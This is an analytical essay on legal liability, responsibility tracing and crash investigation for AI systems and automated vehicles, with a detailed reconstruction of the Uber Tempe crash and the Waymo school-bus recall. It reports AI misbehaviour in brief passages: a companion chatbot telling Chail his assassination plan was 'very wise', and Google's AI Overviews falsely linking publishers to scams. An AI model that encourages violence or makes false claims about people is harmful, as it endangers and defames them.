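Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, interpret such cases differently. In their view, a lawsuit against an object lets a court bind everyone with an interest in it, including people it cannot find, but does not make the object a person. The US Supreme Court's 1828 ruling in *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, for example, did not make the casks responsible for anything. If this is right, a court may be able to seize an ownerless agent's money while still treating the agent as a thing. Alexander and colleagues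 report that every jurisdiction that has ruled on the matter treats AI systems as objects. They doubt that this can last for every future system, since people may want to marry their companion robots or leave them an inheritance.

The main objection to electronic persons, which Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made in 2017, is that people could use them to shield themselves from liability. Suppose the law made each delivery robot a person with $10,000 in its account, and made the robot alone liable for the harm it did. The woman with the broken hip would win her case but collect only $10,000 of the $40,000 she is owed. The developer and the grocery chain would owe her nothing, having in effect capped their liability at $10,000 per robot. The legislature could instead require $1 million of insurance for each robot, but the developer or the chain would have to pay the premiums,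 so it would be simpler to require them to insure themselves.

Governments have benefited from a shield of this kind. The International Tin Council, which they had set up to stabilise the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985 and left enormous debts. The English courts treated it as a legal person separate from its member states, so its creditors could not make those states pay.

Waltermann replies that the law can hold an AI and the people behind it responsible at the same time, so that no one can use the AI to escape liability. That would work, but it would also remove most of the reason for making the robot a person. If the developer remains fully liable and can pay, the woman gains little from being able to sue the robot as well. Personhood would matter mainly for agents without owners, and only if they had money to seize.

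Another obstacle to criminal liability is that most serious crimes require a guilty mind. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers AI agents that hire people through online labour platforms to carry out parts of a crime. The people they hire may not know they are taking part in a crime, and the user may have asked for something legal. The agent itself lacks the legal personhood, capacity to act and guilty mind that the law requires.

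Krook also discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot companion in 2021 that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot replied, "That's very wise." Police later arrested him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. Krook thinks a human who encouraged Chail this way would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable.

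Krook would extend the liability of users, hired workers and developers, and finds holding the AI itself responsible unsatisfying in practice. Abbott and Sarch reached a similar conclusion. Drawing on the law of corporate crime, they argued that a coherent theory of punishing AI is possible when no human criminal can be identified, but they rejected the idea because it would require radical legal changes and might be costly. They preferred modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, perhaps with broader civil liability.

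### When a defendant says that the AI did it

Defendants have the most to gain from treating an AI system as the culprit. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt booked flights in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. It also linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled this out, and the airline refused the refund.

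Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's paraphrase, but it has often been quoted as the airline's own words, including in Schneier (2026), *AI and Liability*. Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Moffatt received 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

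Rivers found Air Canada liable without identifying a culprit or tracing much of how the error happened. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and nobody established who had built it or why it was wrong. The contradiction between two parts of the airline's website was enough. A robot's failure to stop is harder to judge this way, because there may be no equivalent of the correct web page to compare it with.

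California has legislated against the same defence. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) applies to civil cases against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. It bars these defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and the law firm Baker Botts reports that it took effect on 1 January 2026.

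The law is narrower than it may sound. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no examples of defendants using the defence successfully, and noted that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their case. Technet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would exclude relevant evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final text expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

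The developer of the self-adjusting robot therefore could not argue in California that the robot was to blame. It could still argue that no one could have foreseen that the robot would raise its threshold to 70 per cent, which is essentially Matthias's argument. Before the bill passed, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) warned that courts may struggle with harms that developers and deployers could not foresee. The law does not remove that difficulty. If the woman sues for negligence, she still has to show that the developer should have limited how far the threshold could rise.

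A court in Munich went further in a judgment against Google dated 28 May 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely associated two local publishers with scams and subscription traps. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that none of the sources the summaries linked to had made that connection. The court issued a temporary injunction against repeating most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*.

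German courts had treated ordinary search engines as indirectly responsible for what they link to, and so liable only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains why the Munich judges treated AI Overviews differently. The summaries contain new statements produced by a system Google controls, so they count as Google's own. The judges rejected Google's argument that users could check the links themselves. They also noted that victims would otherwise have no effective remedy, because the false claims had never appeared on the source websites.

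The ruling is not final, and So (2026) reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that Google was set to appeal. It also concerns published statements, which are easier to attribute to a company than a robot's movements. Still, the judges treated Google's control over the system as enough to hold it responsible, without asking whether anyone there had intended or foreseen the false claims. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, wants the law to treat AI agents in general as agents of whoever deploys them. He argues that if companies could disown an AI's mistakes but not an employee's, they would have a reason to replace employees with AI.

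Four US states, Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee, have passed laws that rule out AI personhood, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, a survey of bills in twelve states. Tennessee's, which became law in April 2026, excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines of any type from the state code's definition of "person", according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025). In Kentucky, state representative Adrielle Camuel has proposed a law that would deny AI personhood and also prevent people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, as James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*. California's law, by contrast, applies only to civil cases.

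The Regulatory Review calls the personhood bans premature and too categorical. The survey of the twelve states adds that the bans do little to make companies more accountable, since the law can already hold several parties responsible for the same harm. A ban prevents an owner from avoiding liability by shifting it to an electronic person, but it does not determine who should pay.

Bans on legal personhood for AI could matter more for agents that have no owner. The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any governmental entity to grant AI legal personhood or recognise it as a legal person, and the definitions in *Utah Code Ann. § 63G-32-101* (2026) count courts as governmental entities. A Utah judge therefore could not do what Leibo and colleagues propose and enter a judgment against an AI agent as a person. If Alexander and colleagues are right about ships and casks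 of wine, the judge might still be able to seize the agent's money as property.

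## How a crash is traced back to design decisions

People can find out why a machine caused a harm without settling whether anyone deserves punishment for it. Tracing a harm back to design decisions has four steps:

1. Secure the logs before the system overwrites them or someone alters them.
2. Rebuild the sequence of events: what the system detected, what it predicted and what it did.
3. Ask which decisions would have changed the outcome if people had taken them differently.
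4. Find out who took those decisions, what their reasons were and what they knew at the time.

The third step depends on claims about what would have happened otherwise, which investigators test with calculations, simulations and re-enactments. The fourth usually requires records such as design documents, test results and emails, in addition to the machine's own log. A company that logs every second of every trip may still have no record of why its engineers chose a particular setting.

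### Tracing to a person and tracing through records

Lauwaert and Oimann hold the driver with epilepsy responsible for the crash because of an earlier choice. Moral philosophers call this kind of reasoning tracing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, use the example of a drunk driver, whose responsibility traces back to the decision to drink despite knowing they would drive afterward. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

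The drunk driver acts alone, whereas many people contribute to an automated system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore propose a "tracing" condition, which requires at least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and how its use may affect the world. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects.

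At least one person must meet all of the condition's requirements. In one of the paper's examples, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that military commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. This leaves a responsibility gap. The condition also applies before anything goes wrong, since its main purpose is to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent the harm.

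An international software standard, quoted in *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), defines traceability as the degree to which one can establish relationships between items such as requirements, parts of a system and tests. In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll goes further and asks for records that explain how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose. For the delivery robot, this would mean recording why the threshold was 70 per cent, as well as the reading that fell below it. Kroll found that practitioners lack some of the tools that traceability requires.

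Complete records can satisfy the engineers' definition without satisfying the philosophers' condition. For example, they might identify a manager who approved the threshold without understanding what it did.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel.

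The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport crashes without assigning fault, had unusually rich data on this crash. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log recorded no interaction, and a streaming service's records showed that her account played a television show throughout the trip.

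The car's video was less reliable. The woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. Investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see much further than the recording shows.

The driving system's own log allowed them to rebuild the sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the system took her for | Path it predicted |
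|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
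| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane: emergency, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane: alarm, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Bicycle | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The system predicted where an object would go partly from where it had been. But whenever it relabelled the woman, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system treated unknown objects as stationary and assumed that a newly labelled bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of objects that were either standing still or moving alongside the car.

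### The decisions behind the sequence

The changing labels were errors, but they affected the predicted path because Uber had built the system to drop an object's history when its label changed. The system also did not assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might be trying to cross the road. It could predict such a crossing only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

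Uber had also restricted emergency braking. The system could slow the car by at most 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or about 16 mph each second, and could increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began.

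After the one-second delay, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. Uber had designed it not to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe.

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber's system switched these off whenever it was driving. Both companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and Volvo's brake module had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to set priorities so that both systems could run together.

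Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and automatic braking would have started 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver had not reacted, the car would have missed her in 17 of the 20, because slowing down would have given her time to walk clear. In the other three it would have hit her at less than 10 mph.

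Volvo had an interest in this result, and its model assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed for which Volvo had designed its pedestrian detection. But Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom re-enacted the crash at the correct speed on a closed course, using a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

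Uber had removed a human safeguard too. Its test cars originally carried two people, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017 it gave both jobs to one operator, after a new tablet made the note-taking simpler. Uber said this let it put more test cars on the road. The remaining operator now sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and nobody else was in the car to notice if she was watching her phone.

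### How much difference would braking have made?

The following calculation is an illustration based on the recorded speeds and is not a finding by the NTSB. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. If it had immediately braked at 7 m/s², its speed *v* at that point would be given by:

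*v*² = 19.3² − (2 × 7 × 22.3)

The car would have hit her at about 7.8 metres per second (17.5 mph) instead of the recorded 39 mph, with about a fifth of the energy.

However, the system could not brake that hard immediately. Its braking could increase by only 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach the full permitted braking, and impact was 1.2 seconds away. Starting from no braking, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph. That speed might be a few miles per hour lower, because the car was already slowing gently for a planned turn.

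Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up mattered more than its decision to suppress braking for one second. Removing the suppression alone would have made little difference. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

A correct prediction of her path would have mattered even more. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres away, and the system predicted that what it had classified as a bicycle would continue along the next lane. The car could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding either braking limit, so if the system had predicted then that she would cross, it would not have needed emergency braking.

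Uber's simulation also suggests that prediction was the more important problem. In the simulation, software from September 2018 recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, started braking more than 4 seconds before impact, and avoided the crash. By then Uber's engineers knew which crash they had to prevent, so the simulation is better evidence that a fix existed than that they should have found it earlier.

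### What Uber knew, and the danger of hindsight

Uber should have expected jaywalking. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the system was driving. Uber had trained the operators for this with motorised dummies, but its software was poorly equipped to predict jaywalking.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, 2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier disasters, where people knew about the hazards beforehand but social, political and economic factors kept them from acting. Uber also knew that operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it used video from operator-facing cameras to identify 18 who had broken its phone policy. But it usually checked the video only after someone reported a possible violation, and investigators found no evidence that it had ever reviewed this operator's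 video.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing failures by Uber: inadequate risk assessment procedures, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against their complacency. It attributed all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing.

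There is a good case for including the operator, whom prosecutors later charged, among the causes. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. But Volvo's brakes or better path prediction would probably have prevented the crash too, so asking what would have changed the outcome does not single out the operator. The city may also have played a part. The median had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a path, although signs told pedestrians not to cross there, and the city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash.

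On paper, the operator came close to meeting Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two requirements. She had learned about the system's limitations and knew it was her job to intervene. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want designers to find out whether people can do such a job in practice. The NTSB concluded from decades of research that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and get worse at it as the automation becomes more reliable.

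The NTSB attributes the design decisions to Uber's self-driving division, not to particular engineers or managers. That was enough for Uber to repair the system, but it does not identify anyone who understood the system's limits and accepted responsibility for them.

Knowing how a crash ended makes it easy to condemn every decision that led to it. *From Traceability to Justifiability* distinguishes between whether people can trace a decision and whether the evidence available at the time justified it. Uber suppressed braking because false alarms could cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. In the 18 months before the crash, other vehicles had run into the back of its self-driving test cars 25 times. The NTSB does not blame false alarms for those collisions, but the collisions show why needless hard braking could be dangerous.

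The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be technically reasonable, but objected to combining this with not braking when braking could soften a crash but not prevent it. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the suppression, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so the result is weak evidence of what would have happened at 45 mph.

The decision to use one operator is harder to defend given what Uber knew at the time. Uber had already switched off Volvo's automatic braking and restricted its own, leaving the operator as the main protection in an emergency. Each decision might have been tolerable if the other safeguards had remained in place, so investigators who examine the decisions one at a time can miss the danger of combining them.

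### Behaviour that nobody chose

The Tempe crash was comparatively easy to trace because engineers had written down the rules that mattered most. Investigators established that the software discarded an object's history when it gave the object a new label, but they could not identify anyone who had decided that a woman with a bicycle should count as a vehicle. The NTSB treated that misclassification as a foreseeable weakness of object recognition and asked why Uber had not prepared for it.

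Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an algorithm that learned from photographs to tell wolves from huskies. It classified new pictures without a mistake, but it relied on snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. Nobody chose snow as the criterion, so an investigator has to discover it by experiment, for example by testing the algorithm on a picture of a husky in the snow. The investigator can then trace the criterion to whoever selected the photographs and decided how to test the algorithm.

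Tracing a crash back to design decisions is hard even for the people who build automotive perception systems. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) reports interviews with 19 people, seven of whom raised problems with traceability. They said that mixing machine learning with ordinary code makes it hard to find the source of a failure. One explained that a module may work properly by itself but behave strangely when combined with another. The study concludes that engineers need to link requirements to models and datasets as well as to code, and some participants also wanted links to driving scenarios.

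If Uber had used a single neural network that went directly from sensor data to steering and braking, there might have been no separate rule about tracking history for investigators to find. They could still have asked why Uber switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking and removed the second operator, because neither question requires understanding how the network recognised pedestrians. The less people can explain about a learned system, the more investigators have to rely on decisions about its training, testing and the safeguards around it.

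### Who keeps the records

In Tempe, much of the key evidence came from the company under investigation. Uber supplied the data summary and a playback of what the sensors had detected, and its chief of staff belonged to the NTSB's vehicle automation group, alongside a Volvo director. Investigators checked Uber's data on the car's movements against Volvo's factory-fitted modules, and the two agreed. But those modules held only 8 to 15 seconds of data and could not confirm how Uber's software had classified the woman. The module that normally records Volvo's safety systems did not help either, because Uber had switched those systems off.

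Uber had no record of how often its managers had checked the operators' videos, because it kept a record only when they found a violation. A company that expects to be sued also has a reason to withhold the records it does have, and there have been disputes over whether Tesla withheld crash data.

The law requires only some of these records. An event data recorder saves a few seconds of data around a crash, such as the car's speed and whether the driver braked. US rules specify what a recorder must store but do not require carmakers to fit one. The European Union has required them in new cars since July 2024. These recorders show how a car moved, but that is not enough to explain why an automated system failed to brake.

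The EU's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to log events (Article 12) and to have technical documentation (Article 11). Both duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, reports that a regulation adopted in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring. The new date therefore does not apply to AI built into cars. Legislators said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

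The Act's right to an explanation, in Article 86, has applied since 2 August 2026. For the first 16 months, people can ask a company to explain a decision even though it does not yet have to keep the logs that might support an explanation.

### Auditing AI agents

Tracing a failure is harder when several AI agents pass instructions to one another. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, cite a benchmark on which the best existing methods identified the agent responsible for a failure 53.5 per cent of the time, and the exact step only 14.2 per cent. They add that ordinary debugging logs do not prove who wrote an entry or whether any entries are missing, so anyone facing liability can dispute them.

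Audita, a proposed system, makes each agent sign its messages and cite the earlier messages it is acting on. It stores the messages in a record that nobody can alter without detection. After a harm, it replays events with individual commands changed to see which ones affected the outcome. It then grades each party's responsibility between 0 and 1. If two commands were each enough to cause an injury, both receive 0.5, because preventing the injury would have required changing both. A supervisor who should have ordered a halt but did not can also receive a grade.

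Audita reports separately whether a party had a duty, whether it breached that duty, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm followed. In Du and Chen's tests on genuine accidents, it assigned no blame, whereas the AI judges they compared it with always assigned blame to someone. Du and Chen intend the results to inform human and legal judgement, not to replace it.

These guarantees assume that the system can be rerun exactly, that nobody steals the signing keys, and that the parties influence each other only through the recorded messages. The last assumption is especially restrictive. A record limited to messages between agents would miss decisions like Uber's removal of the second operator, which came months before the crash and was not a command to the car.

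Mahale shows that even an accurate record may not identify a single decisive step. He built an artificial chain of four steps, two of which had no effect on the outcome. The outcome depended equally on the other two, a retrieval of information and a final action that followed the retrieved information nine times out of ten.

Investigators can measure a step's effect by rerunning the chain from that step and seeing how the outcome changes, but they need to reuse the original random numbers. AI agents often choose their actions partly at random, so a rerun with fresh random numbers may change every later step as well. In Mahale's example, rerunning the chain with fresh numbers from a useless first step lowered the average outcome from 1 to 0.5, as much as rerunning it from the retrieval. With the original numbers, the useless step had no measured effect. A log should therefore include those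 numbers, or enough information to recreate them.

In about one run in ten, the retrieval appeared to have no effect because its direct influence and its influence through the final action cancelled out. An auditor who measured only the combined effect would wrongly conclude that the retrieval had no influence in those runs.

Mahale then compared two reasonable rules for choosing the decisive step. The first selects the last step that still made a difference, which was the final action in all 60 runs. The second selects the step whose own action made the largest difference, which was the retrieval in 52 of the runs. He has not tested this on a deployed system, but investigators of real crashes face a similar choice. In Tempe, looking for the last chance to prevent the crash draws attention to the operator, while looking for the largest difference may lead back to the software, which repeatedly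 discarded its record of where the woman had been.

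## Investigations and recalls that aim at repair

The investigators in Tempe worked out what Uber needed to fix, but had no power to make anyone fix it. In the United States that power belongs mainly to another agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls. Neither agency has to show that anyone deserves blame before it asks for a repair.

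### The NTSB can only recommend

Under its rules, the NTSB conducts fact-finding investigations with no adverse parties and does not assign fault. It can subpoena evidence. Companies may join an investigation, as Uber and Volvo did, but lawyers and insurers may not represent them in it.

A federal statute, 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), keeps the board's reports out of civil suits for damages. If a finding of probable cause could decide a lawsuit, companies would have a strong reason to treat every interview as if it were trial testimony. The NTSB still lets litigants use its investigators' factual reports. In a suit over the Tempe crash, a lawyer could have used the facts about when the software recognised an emergency, but not the board's conclusion that Uber had an inadequate safety culture.

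The NTSB has no enforcement powers, and Axios' *NTSB warns about lax oversight of new car tech* (2020) noted that both Tesla and NHTSA had ignored its recommendations in the past. In letters dated 11 December, the NTSB (2019) made six recommendations about Tempe, with mixed results:

| Recipient | What the NTSB asked for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Make developers submit a safety self-assessment if they test on public roads, and evaluate what they submit | NHTSA declined in March 2020; both recommendations still open in April 2026, rated "unacceptable response" |
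| Arizona | Make developers apply to test, with a plan for managing risk, and have experts review each application | Still awaiting a response in April 2026 |
| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell all states about the crash and encourage them to do the same | Closed in December 2020 as acceptable |
| Uber's self-driving division | Finish introducing a system for managing safety | Closed in April 2024, after another developer had bought the division |

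The dates and ratings come from the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* and its 2021 comments to NHTSA.

NHTSA (2020) replied on 6 March, within the 90 days the NTSB had requested. It argued that developers had not agreed on how to judge such reports from a safety perspective, and that voluntary disclosure was the best and quickest way to improve transparency. It asked the NTSB to rate this response acceptable, but the NTSB refused.

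NHTSA had a point, since compulsory reports that nobody can evaluate may produce only paperwork. But some of Uber's failures were easy to spot. Even without an agreed measure of safety, an official could have asked whether anyone routinely checked the videos of operators, or what would brake the car if the operator looked away.

The NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) gave an example of what can go wrong when nobody checks an operator's assurances. The operator of a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas had assured NHTSA that a trained attendant would always be able to take control, but when the shuttle had a minor crash on its first day, the attendant could not easily reach the manual controller. The NTSB added that NHTSA did not evaluate developers' voluntary reports, which generally contained little technical information.

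NHTSA has since moved somewhat towards closer oversight. Its *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) proposed a voluntary federal review programme. The regulatory agenda published by OMB, the White House budget office, lists a planned rulemaking to seek public comment on how to assess the performance of automated driving systems, much the same question NHTSA called unsettled in 2020. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (July 2026) reported that the administration was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road.

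### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Crashes are rare, so investigators who wait for them learn slowly. Near misses are much more common, but often only the people involved know about them, and they may keep quiet if they could lose their jobs for reporting them. Aviation rules therefore protect people who report near misses.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead. It removes the names, and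 has received more than two million reports.

The FAA does not use these reports to penalise the people who file them, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, a pilot who reported it within ten days can usually still avoid a fine or suspension. This applies only if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot had not broken the rules in the previous five years.

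Denmark introduced protected reporting for air traffic controllers in 2001. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, reports rose from about 15 a year to 980 in the first year. The new law also made reporting compulsory, so the increase cannot be attributed to protection alone. The increase does not prove that flying became safer, but it gave the controllers' employer far more to learn from. The scheme does not protect people who report accidents, sabotage or negligence due to alcohol or drugs.

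The hardest cases involve recklessness. In 1979 an airline captain, Lowell Ferguson, landed a Boeing 737 at the wrong airport in Wyoming and later claimed protection because he had filed a report. In *Ferguson v. NTSB* (1982), a federal appeals court rejected his claim. It reasoned that someone who turns suddenly and spills a cup of coffee acts inadvertently, while someone who puts the cup on the very edge of a table has chosen to risk a spill, even if they don't want one. By this standard, the manager in the delivery robot case would deserve protection for failing to notice that all the tests took place in daylight, but not for approving the change after reading two reports of near misses at dusk.

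It is unclear how well this would work for AI developers. NASA can hide a pilot's name among thousands of others, but it would be hard to disguise the only company running robotaxis in a city. Pilots also have a personal reason to want problems fixed, because they are on the plane. Protecting individual engineers who report problems seems easier to justify than protecting their employer, which decides how much to spend on testing.

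### What companies have to tell NHTSA

For automated vehicles, NHTSA has required named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes since 2021. The current version of the requirement, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers crashes in which an automated driving system, or driver assistance that both steers and controls speed, was engaged during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. A company must report a crash within five days if someone is killed or taken to hospital, an airbag goes off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit. If the company's vehicle has automated driving, the five-day deadline also applies when any vehicle needs towing. Companies report less serious crashes involving automated driving monthly, mostly when the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

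A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The order imposes no penalty for the crash itself. Like the aviation schemes, it treats making an error differently from hiding one, but it relies on the threat of penalties rather than on reassurance, as NASA's scheme for pilots does. That threat did not stop Cruise, another robotaxi company, from giving NHTSA a false report about a crash in 2023.

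A company also can't report a crash it doesn't know about. The NTSB found that Ford had no mechanism for learning of certain crashes involving its driver assistance systems, including fatal ones in San Antonio and Philadelphia. The NTSB has recommended that new cars with such systems automatically notify the manufacturer of a crash.

The biggest difference from aviation is that the order covers only crashes. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) rejected requests to include near misses because of the added burden on industry. A robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone therefore does not trigger a report, even if it narrowly misses a child.

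NHTSA can still investigate such behaviour if it hears about it from someone else. If a vehicle has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety, the manufacturer must tell NHTSA and fix the defect for free. If the manufacturer does not act, NHTSA can investigate and eventually order a recall, which the manufacturer can contest in court. None of this requires proof that the manufacturer was careless. NHTSA can also open a recall query to check whether an earlier recall worked.

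### Waymo and the school buses

Cases involving Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, have used most parts of this system. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October 2025 into Waymo cars that failed to stop properly for school buses (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Three months later, a report under the crash order prompted NHTSA to investigate a Waymo car that struck a child near a school (NHTSA, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

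Waymo traced the bus problem to an interaction between two features, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA. Its cars were already designed to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how they predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

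The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, Waymo's Safety Board decided to issue a recall. The company filed the recall on 10 December, reporting 12 related citations and no collisions.

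By then Waymo, which owned all the cars, had already updated them, so there was nothing left to recall in the usual sense. The filing was still useful because it put a cause, a remedy and a completion date on the public record, where NHTSA could check them.

NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 on 6 November 2026. In its text, the agency states that most of the incidents it had identified occurred after 17 November 2025, when the fix was supposedly complete. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

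Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). This is encouraging if true, but a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation, and the period includes the summer holidays.

NHTSA's "majority" is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and perhaps 36 school weeks passed between the fix and the query. If NHTSA counted incidents over both periods and the fleet stayed the same size, more than half of the violations would have come after the fix even if it had cut the weekly number by 70 per cent. Outsiders cannot calculate the actual change in the weekly rate because NHTSA keeps the total count confidential.

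At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a question to a human assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that five other vehicles also passed the bus. Removing the car's tendency to get out of a bus's way would not have corrected the assistant's answer, so Waymo may have fixed the cause it found without removing the danger.

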